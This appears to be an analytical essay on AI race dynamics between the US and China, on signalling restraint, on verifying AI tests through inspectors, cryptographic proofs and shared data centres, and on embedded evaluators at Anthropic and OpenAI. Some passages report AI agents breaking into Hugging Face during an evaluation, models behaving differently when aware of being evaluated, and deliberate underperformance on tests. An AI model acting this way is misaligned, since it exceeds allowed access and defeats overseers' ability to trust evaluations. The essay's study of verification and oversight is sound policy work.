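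Suppose the return is 2.8. If the rival ignored all warnings, both kinds of laboratory would warn equally often, and 60% of warnings would come from advanced ones, so the rival would want to accelerate. If the rival always accelerated after a warning, an advanced laboratory would lose 4 to gain 2.8 and so would never warn. Every warning would then come from a laboratory that was not advanced, and the rival would have no reason to accelerate.

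In equilibrium, the rival accelerates after half of the warnings. An advanced laboratory expects to lose 2 if it warns, so it warns only when preparing the warning costs less than 0.8, which happens 8% of the time. Any other laboratory expects to lose 1 and warns 18% of the time. Of 1,000 laboratories with dangerous findings, 600 are advanced and 48 of those warn, as do 72 of the other 400. Since 48 of the 120 warnings come from advanced laboratories, the rival believes there is exactly a 40% chance that a given warning came from one, which makes it indifferent between accelerating and not accelerating.

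When *q* is larger than *u*, as it is here, the rival's chance of accelerating after a warning is *b*/*b*<sup>†</sup>, up to a maximum of 1. The threshold is

*b*<sup>†</sup> = *K*<sub>H</sub> + (1 − *q*)*u*(*K*<sub>H</sub> − *K*<sub>L</sub>)/(*q* − *u*) = 4 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 2)/0.2 = 5.6

The last column of the table is based on the assumptions that defenders who receive a warning cut the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and that a rival's acceleration raises it by 4 points.

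| Return to reporting (*b*) | Advanced laboratories that warn | Others that warn | Rival's belief that the sender is advanced | Chance that the rival accelerates | Change in accident risk per warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 6% | 13.5% | 40% | 37.5% | −1.5 points |
| 2.8 | 8% | 18% | 40% | 50% | −1 point |
| 4.2 | 12% | 27% | 40% | 75% | 0 |
| 5.6 | 16% | 36% | 40% | 100% | +1 point |

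Doubling the return from 2.8 to 5.6 doubles the number of warnings and makes pursuit certain, so the rival accelerates four times as often overall, but its belief about the sender stays at 40%. An official who checked only the published warnings would find them as accurate as before and from the same mix of laboratories, and could easily miss that the race had sped up.

### When warnings still lower the risk

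Ding proves that if a laboratory's only benefit from reporting is a lower risk of an accident that would also hurt it, voluntary warnings reduce that risk overall, even though some provoke the rival. Such a laboratory would not issue a warning that it expected to make an accident more likely.

Outside rewards such as subsidies or good publicity weaken this guarantee, because a laboratory may warn for the sake of the reward. In the example, warnings raise the risk once the return exceeds 4.2. Some reward can still be useful, because a laboratory that ignores the harm to others will warn too rarely. A return of 2.1 gives the lowest risk when both the frequency of warnings and the rival's response are counted.

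Compulsory publication would backfire in this example. Advanced laboratories would produce 60% of the published findings, so the rival would accelerate after every one. Confidential reports to defenders work better. Suppose a laboratory can report publicly for a return of 2.8 or confidentially for a return of 2.4, which is lower because a confidential report reaches fewer defenders. Of the advanced laboratories that report, about half then choose to do so confidentially. The rival accelerates after only 10% of public warnings, down from 50%, and defenders hear of about 25% of dangerous findings, up from 12%.

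Ding's model is about laboratories, and applying it to states is an inference. Ding's guarantee doesn't cover a state that publishes dangerous findings to win a rival's trust, because that state is seeking an outside reward. A warning meant to signal restraint could therefore make an accident more likely. But a real government might find a warning reassuring and slow down, whereas the rival in the model learns nothing about restraint from one.

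Confidential channels are also harder to arrange between states, because the rival has networks to defend. If Washington wanted Chinese banks to protect themselves from a new kind of attack, it would have to warn people who answer to the government that decides how fast China develops AI. For flaws in widely used software, the maker can avoid this problem by releasing a patch that protects users in both countries without mentioning which model found the flaw. A new method of making pathogens could not be patched this way.

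### Whether rivals should know each other's strength

Ding assumes that the rival could still catch up. If the sender's lead were too large to overcome, news of progress would discourage the rival instead. The size of the gap is also central to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), which models two states racing to build a dangerous technology. Each state can improve its chance of winning by giving up some safety, but the more safety the winner has given up, the more likely a disaster that hurts both.

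In one example, each state values winning at 1, a safe victory by its rival at 0.1 and a disaster at 0, and the state with even the smallest advantage wins the race. Abandoning safety completely would add 1 to a state's performance. If both states know each other's strength, a leader that is 0.9 ahead can keep full safety and still win, so there is no risk of disaster. With a lead of 0.45 the risk is 50%, and with a lead of 0.09 it is 90%, because the leader must give up nearly all its safety to stay in front.

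If each state knows only its own strength, it can't react to a close rival in this way. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is more dangerous than this kind of secrecy only when small advantages matter a great deal. In one of their examples, the crossover comes where a performance lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning. When small advantages matter less than that, openness is safer because states that find they are far apart compete less.

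In one model, states that don't even know their own strength are never more reckless than states that do. Testing gives a state that knowledge, so in this model testing could increase the danger. But the model leaves out a major benefit of testing, which is that it helps developers find and fix faults.

Four historical cases illustrate their argument:

| | Small gap with the leader | Large gap with the leader |
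|---|---|---|
| **Strength secret** | South Africa's nuclear programme: rivals did not join a race | Intercontinental missiles in the 1950s: rapid build-up |
| **Strength public** | The space race after Sputnik: intense competition | The Non-Proliferation Treaty: most states don't try to catch up |

Nikita Khrushchev boasted in October 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that real proof of Soviet strength might have discouraged the Americans. This is hard to establish, because the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in the same month as Khrushchev's boast, on a rocket designed as a missile, and the United States responded by racing.

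Secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that face a shared risk of disaster whenever the stronger firm's AI outruns safety research. If the risk is high enough, both firms may keep to the pace of safety research without a regulator, because each expects the other to respond if it races. Suppose safety research advances at half the speed of all-out AI development. A firm that races for two months before its rival notices gains a lead worth one month of all-out development. If it can hide its progress for six months, its lead grows to three months, so cheating becomes more tempting.

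Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, a state that hid its strongest models to avoid provoking a race would also make an agreed slowdown harder to sustain. Regular mutual disclosure may be less provocative than a sudden announcement, because neither side would discover all at once that it had fallen behind.

### What rivals could safely share

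*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. Cooperation could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose other national secrets, or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage.

They rate all four risks as minimal for shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, because these mostly record what both sides already know. Research on verification is nearly as safe, although a partner could hide a back door in a jointly built system and use it to fake compliance. Cooperation on evaluations carries more risk, especially of exposing secrets, and so does shared infrastructure such as computing clusters. These are expert judgements about broad areas, and the risk varies a good deal within each one.

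Techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities are particularly sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which helps evaluators find out what the model can do but also makes it better at many tasks. A state that taught its rival such a technique could improve both the rival's tests and its models.

For the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects between the United States and China, their criteria suggest roughly this order, from least to most revealing.

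| What the two sides could share | What a rival would learn about the testing | What else it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of incidents and lists of dangers to test for | Which dangers officials have considered | Very little |
| Rules on when to test and which results should stop a release | What the state says it would do | Little, if the rules are general |
| Software for running tests, and ways to keep test questions out of training data | How competent the testers are | Little, if it contains no sensitive tests |
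| Techniques for drawing out hidden abilities | How hard the testers look for danger | Ways to make the rival's models more capable |
| Hacking or biological tests, with results for current models | What the testers found | The state's strength, and expert knowledge useful for attacks |

The items safest to share are also the easiest for an unrestrained state to provide, since it could agree on a definition or publish a rule without testing anything. Detailed results would be better evidence of restraint, but they would reveal more to a rival. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict in arms control.

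Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, is more hopeful about talks between experts. He accepts that learning how to test for an ability is sometimes close to learning how to build it. But he would share a technique even with an adversary if it made models 25% safer and only 2% more capable. He also argues that a conversation often reveals whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger and worked on safeguards, which a government that had done neither would find hard to fake.

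Sheehan says that a technical conversation about testing shows understanding, but a state with excellent testers may still be unrestrained. If technical exchanges prove too risky, he suggests discussing broader approaches to testing instead. That would protect secrets, but it would also make it easier for officials who had done little work to sound competent.

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, its locks on nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early locks were simple enough to describe without exposing sensitive information about the weapons. Rivals may be able to share some AI testing tools in the same way. The British government's Inspect software, for example, runs tests without determining what they contain, so two rivals could both use it while keeping their most dangerous tests secret.

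A state could also wait to share full results until it had replaced the model it tested. The results would then reveal less about its current strength, and a rival with access to the old model could try to reproduce them. The state would still have to leave out any technique that worked equally well on newer models, and the rival would learn only that testing had once been thorough.

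## Proving that tests were done without revealing the model

Secrecy lets an unrestrained state replace genuine tests with a sham, so a rival that wants to rely on testing needs a way to detect shams. The larger the testing programme, the less reliable the rival's checks need to be. In the earlier example, trust is worth 10 and a sham costs 0.6 a unit. If the rival detects a sham with probability *d*, a sham of *x* units is worthwhile only while 10(1 − *d*) is greater than 0.6*x*. A 70% chance of detection is therefore enough to deter a sham of 5 units, and a 40% chance is enough to deter one of 10 units.

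These figures assume that the rival never mistakes honest testing for a sham. Suppose it does so with probability *f*. A restrained state pays for its tests either way but keeps the value of trust only if the rival judges them honest, so it will run a programme costing *x* units only if 10(1 − *f*) is at least *x*.

| Size of programme | Detection needed to deter a sham | Highest false-alarm rate a restrained state will accept |
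|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70% | 50% |
| 8 | 52% | 20% |
| 9 | 46% | 10% |
| 10 | 40% | 0% |

A larger programme is less profitable to fake, but it leaves an honest state less room for other people's mistakes.

False alarms also make accusations hard to interpret. Suppose the checks catch 70% of shams and wrongly flag 10% of honest states. If half of 100 states run shams, the checks produce 35 correct accusations and 5 false ones. If deterrence works so well that only 5 states run shams, the checks produce 3 or 4 correct accusations and 9 or 10 false ones, so about 73% of accusations are false. A rival that responded to every accusation by racing would destroy an agreement that was working.

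The rival could require a second, independent check before reacting. Honest states would then fail both checks only 1% of the time, but shams would fail both 49% of the time, which is too low to deter a sham of 5 units and just high enough to deter one of 9. In practice the checks may not be independent, because something unusual about an honest laboratory that sets off the first may well set off the second.

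### How inspectors can check a warhead without seeing it

Arms controllers have worked on a similar problem for decades. A treaty limiting nuclear warheads might require inspectors to confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a warhead, but a warhead's radiation reveals details of its design. A device called an information barrier measures the radiation and shows the inspector only a conclusion, usually as a green or red light.

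From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such a system in a project called the Trilateral Initiative. A detector would measure the plutonium inside a sealed container, and a light would turn green only if the plutonium was weapons-grade and weighed more than an agreed minimum.

The owner of the warhead worries that the device stores the raw measurements, and the inspector worries that the owner has rigged its light. One remedy is to build several identical devices and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart. Suppose the owner has rigged five of ten devices to show green for a fake warhead. The fake passes only if the inspector uses a rigged device and takes apart an unrigged one, which happens about 28% of the time (5/10 × 5/9).

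In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to verify a warhead without producing readings that must be kept secret. The inspector sends neutrons through the warhead and counts how many reach each detector. If a genuine warhead would let 700 neutrons through to one detector, the owner secretly loads that detector with a count of 300 beforehand, so that it finishes at 1,000, and prepares the others to finish at 1,000 too. The identical totals reveal nothing about the design, but a fake that let 850 neutrons through to that detector would produce a total of 1,150. The inspector randomly chooses which set of detectors to use on the suspect object and which on a reference warhead, so an owner who had adjusted one set to suit a fake would probably be caught.

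The neutron method works only if the reference warhead is genuine. Inspectors could choose it at random from missiles on duty, since a state is unlikely to rely on fakes for its defence. Anyone who checks an AI test needs similar assurance that the tested model is one the state really uses.

The precedent is more encouraging technically than diplomatically. The Trilateral Initiative ended before any inspections took place, and no treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to confirm that a warhead is genuine.

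### Turning a test into a claim that a rival can check

In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published a paper by Chinese and Western researchers on how the United States and China might check each other's AI commitments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. It also examines how to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims.

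Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature because AI companies don't make standard safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. A rival would learn very little from even a perfect check of a vague claim.

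Suppose an American developer tells Beijing that, before release, its new model solved fewer than 5 of 100 agreed hacking tasks.

With oversight, the developer keeps the model on its own computers and admits inspectors whom both governments accept. The inspectors watch the tests, read the records and compute a hash, a short code that identifies the file containing the model's weights. They then send Beijing a signed statement with the date, the hash and the word "passed". Beijing never sees the weights, the tasks or the model's answers.

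Inspection can fail if the developer shows the inspectors the wrong model or if the inspectors are biased, careless or secretly working for someone else. It is still the easiest approach to start with, because it needs no new technology. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the United States, China and the European Union already require some self-reporting by developers, but says this does not replace outside checks.

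### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

American companies began trying a form of oversight in the autumn of 2026. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, and called this the key step in making any promise about the pace of development verifiable. Anthropic then announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, with each company expecting to invest at least $1 billion over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

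On 15 October Anthropic said it had started giving this kind of access to a team from METR. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The evaluators would see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto their reports.

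METR's reports that autumn show how these rights work in practice. One was a fairly light review, based only on an internal Anthropic risk report and written under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing.

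In another review, a METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team saw performance data for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees, though its access had limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that this time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, because it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

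The evaluators with deeper access had to leave out more of what they saw. This is the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control, and a right to publish doesn't remove it. METR did gain the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers can then at least distinguish evidence that someone has seen from evidence that may not exist, whereas Ronald Dye's silent senders could not prove which it was. But a careful company and one with something to hide could give the same reason for redacting.

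In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic in public makes its agreement on the overall risk more believable.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors are to evaluate the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe the terms of their respective agreements, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good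 Evaluators*, quotes more of Apollo's terms.

| | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the pilot | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Limited by agreed rules | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Redactions | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
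| Other limits on publication | Nothing learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results for models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator may say about the limits | How redactions affect its conclusions, and whether OpenAI declined to confirm something | What it asked to see, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

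Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators access like an employee's. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

A foreign government would probably care most about the ban on publishing results for internal models. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. With the ban, Beijing would therefore learn least about the models that may be most dangerous. Transluce's terms suggest a partial remedy, since they let a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receive the unredacted report. Two governments could likewise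 send full reports to a small body they both trusted and publish a shorter version, though they would first have to agree on who sat on that body.

### Why Beijing might still distrust the evaluators

Some Americans don't trust these arrangements either. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR's staff are too close to the company socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote before METR published its autumn reports, and the finding about the early-warning threshold is some evidence against the charge. The point about authority still stands, because a company that can end an inspection at any time can do so just before the inspectors find something.

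Beijing would also have reason to doubt American evaluators because the US government might be able to order them to stay silent, and no agreement with a company can rule that out. The evaluators also examine companies, while Beijing worries at least as much about how the American armed forces use the companies' models.

Evaluators from a neutral country, or teams with members from both sides, might be more credible to Beijing but harder for Washington to let in. OpenAI insists on approving each member of Transluce's team in advance, partly for security reasons. A government would insist on the same for foreign inspectors, and it could use that right to exclude the most capable ones. The fear that inspectors may be spies is sometimes justified, since the CIA had agents in the teams that inspected Iraq.

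Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. Repeatable tests would particularly help a rival, because it could have someone else rerun them and rely less on anyone's word. The tests would still have to run on a model that the developer doesn't want to hand over.

### Mathematical proofs

Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes cryptographic techniques that let one party run a program on its private data while another, without seeing that data, can be certain that the result came from the right program and the right data. Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

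For the hacking tasks, the procedure might run as follows:

1. Before release, the developer publishes a hash of the model's weights. Changing even one weight would change the hash, so the developer can't substitute another model later.
2. The two sides fix the tasks and the program that will grade the answers.
3. The developer runs the model on its own computers and produces a short mathematical proof that the model with that hash gave the answers, and that the grading program counted fewer than 5 successes.
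4. Beijing checks the proof on its own computers. It sees the hash and the result, but not the weights or the answers.

Part of this now exists as a prototype. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, an open-source tool that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a given response came from it. The post suggests that such proofs could help verify agreements on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times ordinary inference.

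Even with this overhead, proving the tests would cost little compared with training the model. Suppose running the hacking tasks normally costs $10,000. At 80 times the price, the proved version would cost $800,000, or 0.08% of a billion-dollar training run. A developer could not afford to prove every answer it gives to millions of users, but it could prove a random sample. Proving one answer in a thousand would add about 8% to its costs. If it secretly used a different model for 1% of its answers, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of exposing it.

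Hacking tests are harder to verify because the model has to send commands to a simulated network and react to the results, perhaps thousands of times. A proof that covered only the model's responses would leave Beijing unsure whether the network was a fair test. The proof would also have to cover the simulation, or an inspector would have to watch the simulation run.

A valid proof can also support a misleading result. The developer might have trained the model to do badly on these tasks, or the tasks might be too easy to reveal anything. If the developer knows the tasks beforehand, it can prepare for them, but if Beijing supplies them in secret, Beijing reveals what its own hackers know. Proofs remove the need to trust the developer about which model gave the answers, but someone still has to judge whether the test was sound.

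### Shared data centres

Rival states could run the test on equipment that neither side controls alone. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, outlines a scheme in which one state, the Prover, shows its compliance and another, the Verifier, checks it. The Prover's data centres contain special-purpose verification hardware, and a separate "mutually verified" data centre runs calculations without revealing private data.

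For the hacking tasks, hardware in the developer's data centre could record hashes of the models that run there. The developer would then send an encrypted copy of one of those models to the shared centre, whose equipment and software both governments had examined. Beijing could also supply its tasks in encrypted form. The shared centre would run the test, release the result and the model's hash, and erase everything else. This would keep the weights and answers hidden from Beijing and the tasks hidden from the developer.

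The shared centre would act as a very large information barrier. It can keep both sides' secrets, whereas ordinary inspectors would have to read them, and it can run a test with a simulated network at close to normal speed. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from a research institute that favours international limits on AI, adds that AI systems could conduct some evaluations themselves without leaking sensitive data. Both rivals would then have to trust the AI doing the checking.

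The developer would have to bring its model, its most valuable file, into a building that its rival's engineers had helped design. A hidden flaw in a chip or a cable might let the rival steal the model, or let the developer fake a pass. Inspectors can take apart a simple radiation detector and understand every component, but a modern AI chip has billions of transistors, and examining one thoroughly usually destroys it. The two sides would therefore have to rely on random samples from a large stock. They would also need a host country that wouldn't seize the models.

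Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules about what happens inside data centres, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. Their estimate is fairly cautious about technology, since they assume that training can spread across many small sites and that armed forces use AI for secret purposes, but it doesn't cover whether states will have the political will. In July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

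Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons even after five years, which is a serious gap for a rival that fears attack more than accidents.

### Undeclared models

Inspectors, proofs and shared data centres can be used to check a model that a state has declared. But even if the state can't fake a test, it can run a genuine one on a harmless model and hide a stronger model. Harack and colleagues list the uneven burden of proving negative claims among the challenges of AI verification. Finding one secret model would disprove a state's claim that it has none, but inspectors could search for years without proving the claim true.

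A state that wants to cheat will choose the method its rival is least likely to detect. Suppose the rival would catch a faked test result 95% of the time and an undeclared model 30% of the time, and both deceptions cost the same. The state will hide a model, so *d* is 30%, which is too low to deter even a sham of 10 units. Better proofs that raised the 95% to 99% would leave *d* at 30%.

Suppose there is also a 20% chance that an employee reports the hidden model, independently of what the rival's other methods find. The chance of detection then rises to 44% (1 − 0.7 × 0.8). This exceeds the 43% needed to deter a sham of 9.5 units, and a restrained state would still gain 0.5 from genuine testing if there were no false alarms. MIRI notes that whistleblowers have helped expose misconduct in other sensitive industries. But 20% may be optimistic for a secret military project, where an employee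 who told a foreign inspector could go to prison for life.

Chips are easier to count than models, so a rival could ask a state to account for all its chips. Such a count becomes less useful as algorithms improve. Suppose training a leading model takes 100,000 chips today and a state has hidden 20,000. If the number needed halves every year, the hidden chips will be enough to train an equally capable model in less than two and a half years. The count would also miss a copy of an existing model, which fits on a few storage drives and takes far fewer chips to run than to train.

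A rival also needs to know that the state uses the model it tested. A hash of the weights helps, but even a harmless update changes it, so the two sides would have to agree on which changes required a new test. The hash would also still match if the model were given other instructions or better tools, or if the developer's outside filters were removed, though these changes can make the same weights behave quite differently. Random checks could cover a public service but hardly a classified network, and the Pentagon's demand for models without safeguards suggests that the version used there might be untested.

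Even when the right model is tested, a pass doesn't guarantee good behaviour afterwards. Apollo Research reports that, in its joint work with OpenAI, models' awareness of being evaluated affected how they behaved. MIRI thinks evaluation methods might catch up if an international agreement slowed AI progress. Governments would then have to make the agreement before they had reliable tests.

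## How people and governments have read costly signals

A rival that could verify every test would still have to decide what the tests meant. In signaling models, the receiver knows what a signal costs each type of sender and updates its beliefs correctly. Real observers may overlook the cost, misread it, or have already made up their minds. Most of the evidence on how they respond comes from experiments with Americans and from the last years of the Cold War.

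### Four kinds of cost in an experiment

Quek tested his four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults he recruited online in December 2017. They read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each participant learned about only one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

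| Kind of cost | Average rating at no cost | At low cost | At high cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For all four kinds of cost, threats were rated most credible when the cost was high, but for installment costs the rise of 0.35 over a free threat could easily be chance (p = 0.147). At the low level, only reducible costs made a threat more credible than a free one. With the other three kinds, low-cost threats scored slightly worse than free ones, though these differences could be chance too. Fearon had suggested that a half-hearted signal might reveal that the sender was unwilling to bear the cost of a full one. If people read restraint in the same way, a token testing budget may persuade a rival no better than a public statement alone.

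Everyone in the first column read about a threat that carried no cost, yet average ratings still ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 across the kinds of cost, a wider gap than the effect of high sunk costs. Differences in the wording of the scenarios probably explain this. Ratings for reducible costs rose the most partly because they started lowest, and at the high level they were no higher than those for tied hands.

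Quek also studied threats of war rather than promises of restraint, and he left out real countries so that participants' existing opinions would not interfere. Such opinions are a large part of the problem between the United States and China.

*Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) reports earlier experiments in which people played a game for money. Quek designed the game so that, in theory, only determined senders would pay for a signal. Senders he had made more determined did pay more often, but receivers were just as likely to back down without the payment as with it. After a free threat, 51% of receivers online and 56% of those in a laboratory at MIT backed down. A government that delays a valuable model for testing knows what it has given up and may wrongly assume that its rival has noticed.

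Receivers seem to understand tied hands better. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) asked 1,404 Americans to imagine a foreign leader who threatened an American military base and then backed down. Respondents expected this leader's approval at home to be 29 percentage points lower than that of a leader who had made no threat. The difference was about the same for dictators and elected leaders. Americans might therefore accept that a public promise binds Chinese leaders too, although the experiment didn't test promises.

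The Cuban missile crisis gives mixed support to the idea that leaders heed costly signals. Takei and colleagues note that Khrushchev apparently paid little attention to the political damage Kennedy would suffer at home if he backed down. According to Quek, Khrushchev was impressed by a report that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Those preparations would be useful mainly if war came, much as some test equipment is useful only for testing.

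### Experiments on reassurance

In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's two-stage game on 321 people at Purdue University, almost all of them undergraduates. A computer paired the players at random and privately assigned each one a type, either benign (restrained) or hostile (unrestrained). Everyone knew the chance that their partner was benign, which was a third, a half or two-thirds. The first round was worth between one-fifth and two times as much as the second.

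The players responded to the stakes in the direction Kydd predicted. When the first round was worth little, many hostile players cooperated in it to win trust, and benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves. When the first round was worth twice as much as the second, benign players made almost 85% of the cooperative moves, but far fewer of them risked cooperating. Pairs of benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were moderate.

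But cooperation was much rarer than the theory predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust, benign pairs should always have cooperated in the second round. At the level of stakes that produced the most cooperation, they did so just over 40% of the time. Even when trust started high, the rate peaked at 54%.

Excessive caution cost the players money. In one high-trust condition, a benign player could expect to earn $0.91 by cooperating first and $0.65 by refusing. Across the conditions where cooperating first made sense, benign players refused 43% of the time. Those who refused guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated.

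Low initial trust made reassurance harder, although Kydd had argued that the right stakes could overcome any amount of mistrust. When players started with a one-in-three chance that their partner was benign, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time at moderate stakes. Chris McGuire rates China's willingness to keep its commitments as "low", and an American official who shares that view starts from a similar position.

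### Power, reputation and rivalry

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, studied what makes a promise of restraint believable. In March 2018 they presented 1,028 Americans with a hypothetical crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan and promised peaceful relations in return. The scenario varied which country was militarily stronger in the region and whether China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more.

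A record of keeping the earlier agreement raised belief in China's promise by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. Chinese military superiority lowered that belief by about a fifth of a point but made China's threats more believable. These effects are modest, and China's record explained only about 2% of the variation in answers. If these effects carry over to AI, the leading country will find it hardest to reassure others, and a history of restraint will help it do so.

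Observers also judge rivals and allies differently. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, told 1,515 Americans that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up. Some also read that the build-up broke an earlier commitment to peace. This information reduced the share who would believe China's future commitments by 18 percentage points. For Japan the drop was only 5 points, which could be due to chance. If the same pattern applies to AI, China might lose more of Washington's trust by breaking a promise to test AI than Britain would. That would give Beijing more reason to keep such a promise, but Americans may also judge an ambiguous case harshly.

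*Quick on the Draw* (Kim, 2022) found that Americans saw the mobilisation of a small part of a foreign army as credible evidence of hostility, but didn't see the removal of even a large part as conciliatory. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) studied reactions to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The Americans most willing to change their minds needed the least reassurance, so costly signals could widen disagreement among the people they were meant to persuade.

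### From survey respondents to governments

Most of these participants were ordinary Americans or students, and none of the studies sampled Chinese officials. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) instead surveyed members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Sunk costs and tied hands made threats more credible to them, as they did to the public. But members differed considerably in how much they believed the signals, and their general attitudes to foreign policy explained these differences better than their military or political experience did.

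The direction of the effects may therefore carry over to governments, but their size is less certain. Policymakers may reason more carefully about an opponent's incentives than students do, in which case Kydd's theory would predict their behaviour better than it predicted the students'. They also have intelligence reports and time to discuss them. But they have often spent years forming an opinion of their rival, and their jobs may depend on not appearing naive.

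### The Soviet nuclear test moratorium

On 29 July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, who had led the Soviet Union for less than five months, announced a moratorium on Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to join. It would begin on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. Nuclear tests help states develop weapons, so restraint meant not testing, whereas in the argument about AI it means investing in testing.

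The Reagan administration refused to join Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear testing and carried out 14 tests in 1986 alone. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times before the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, a few weeks after the first American test of that year.

American officials dismissed the moratorium as propaganda. They said that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests and would lose little by pausing. They also remembered 1961, when Moscow had ended an earlier pause with a large series of tests that it had evidently prepared in advance. Even a Soviet Union with no intention of restraint would have gained if the Americans had joined, because joining would have stopped the nuclear tests that American laboratories were using in research for Reagan's missile defence programme.

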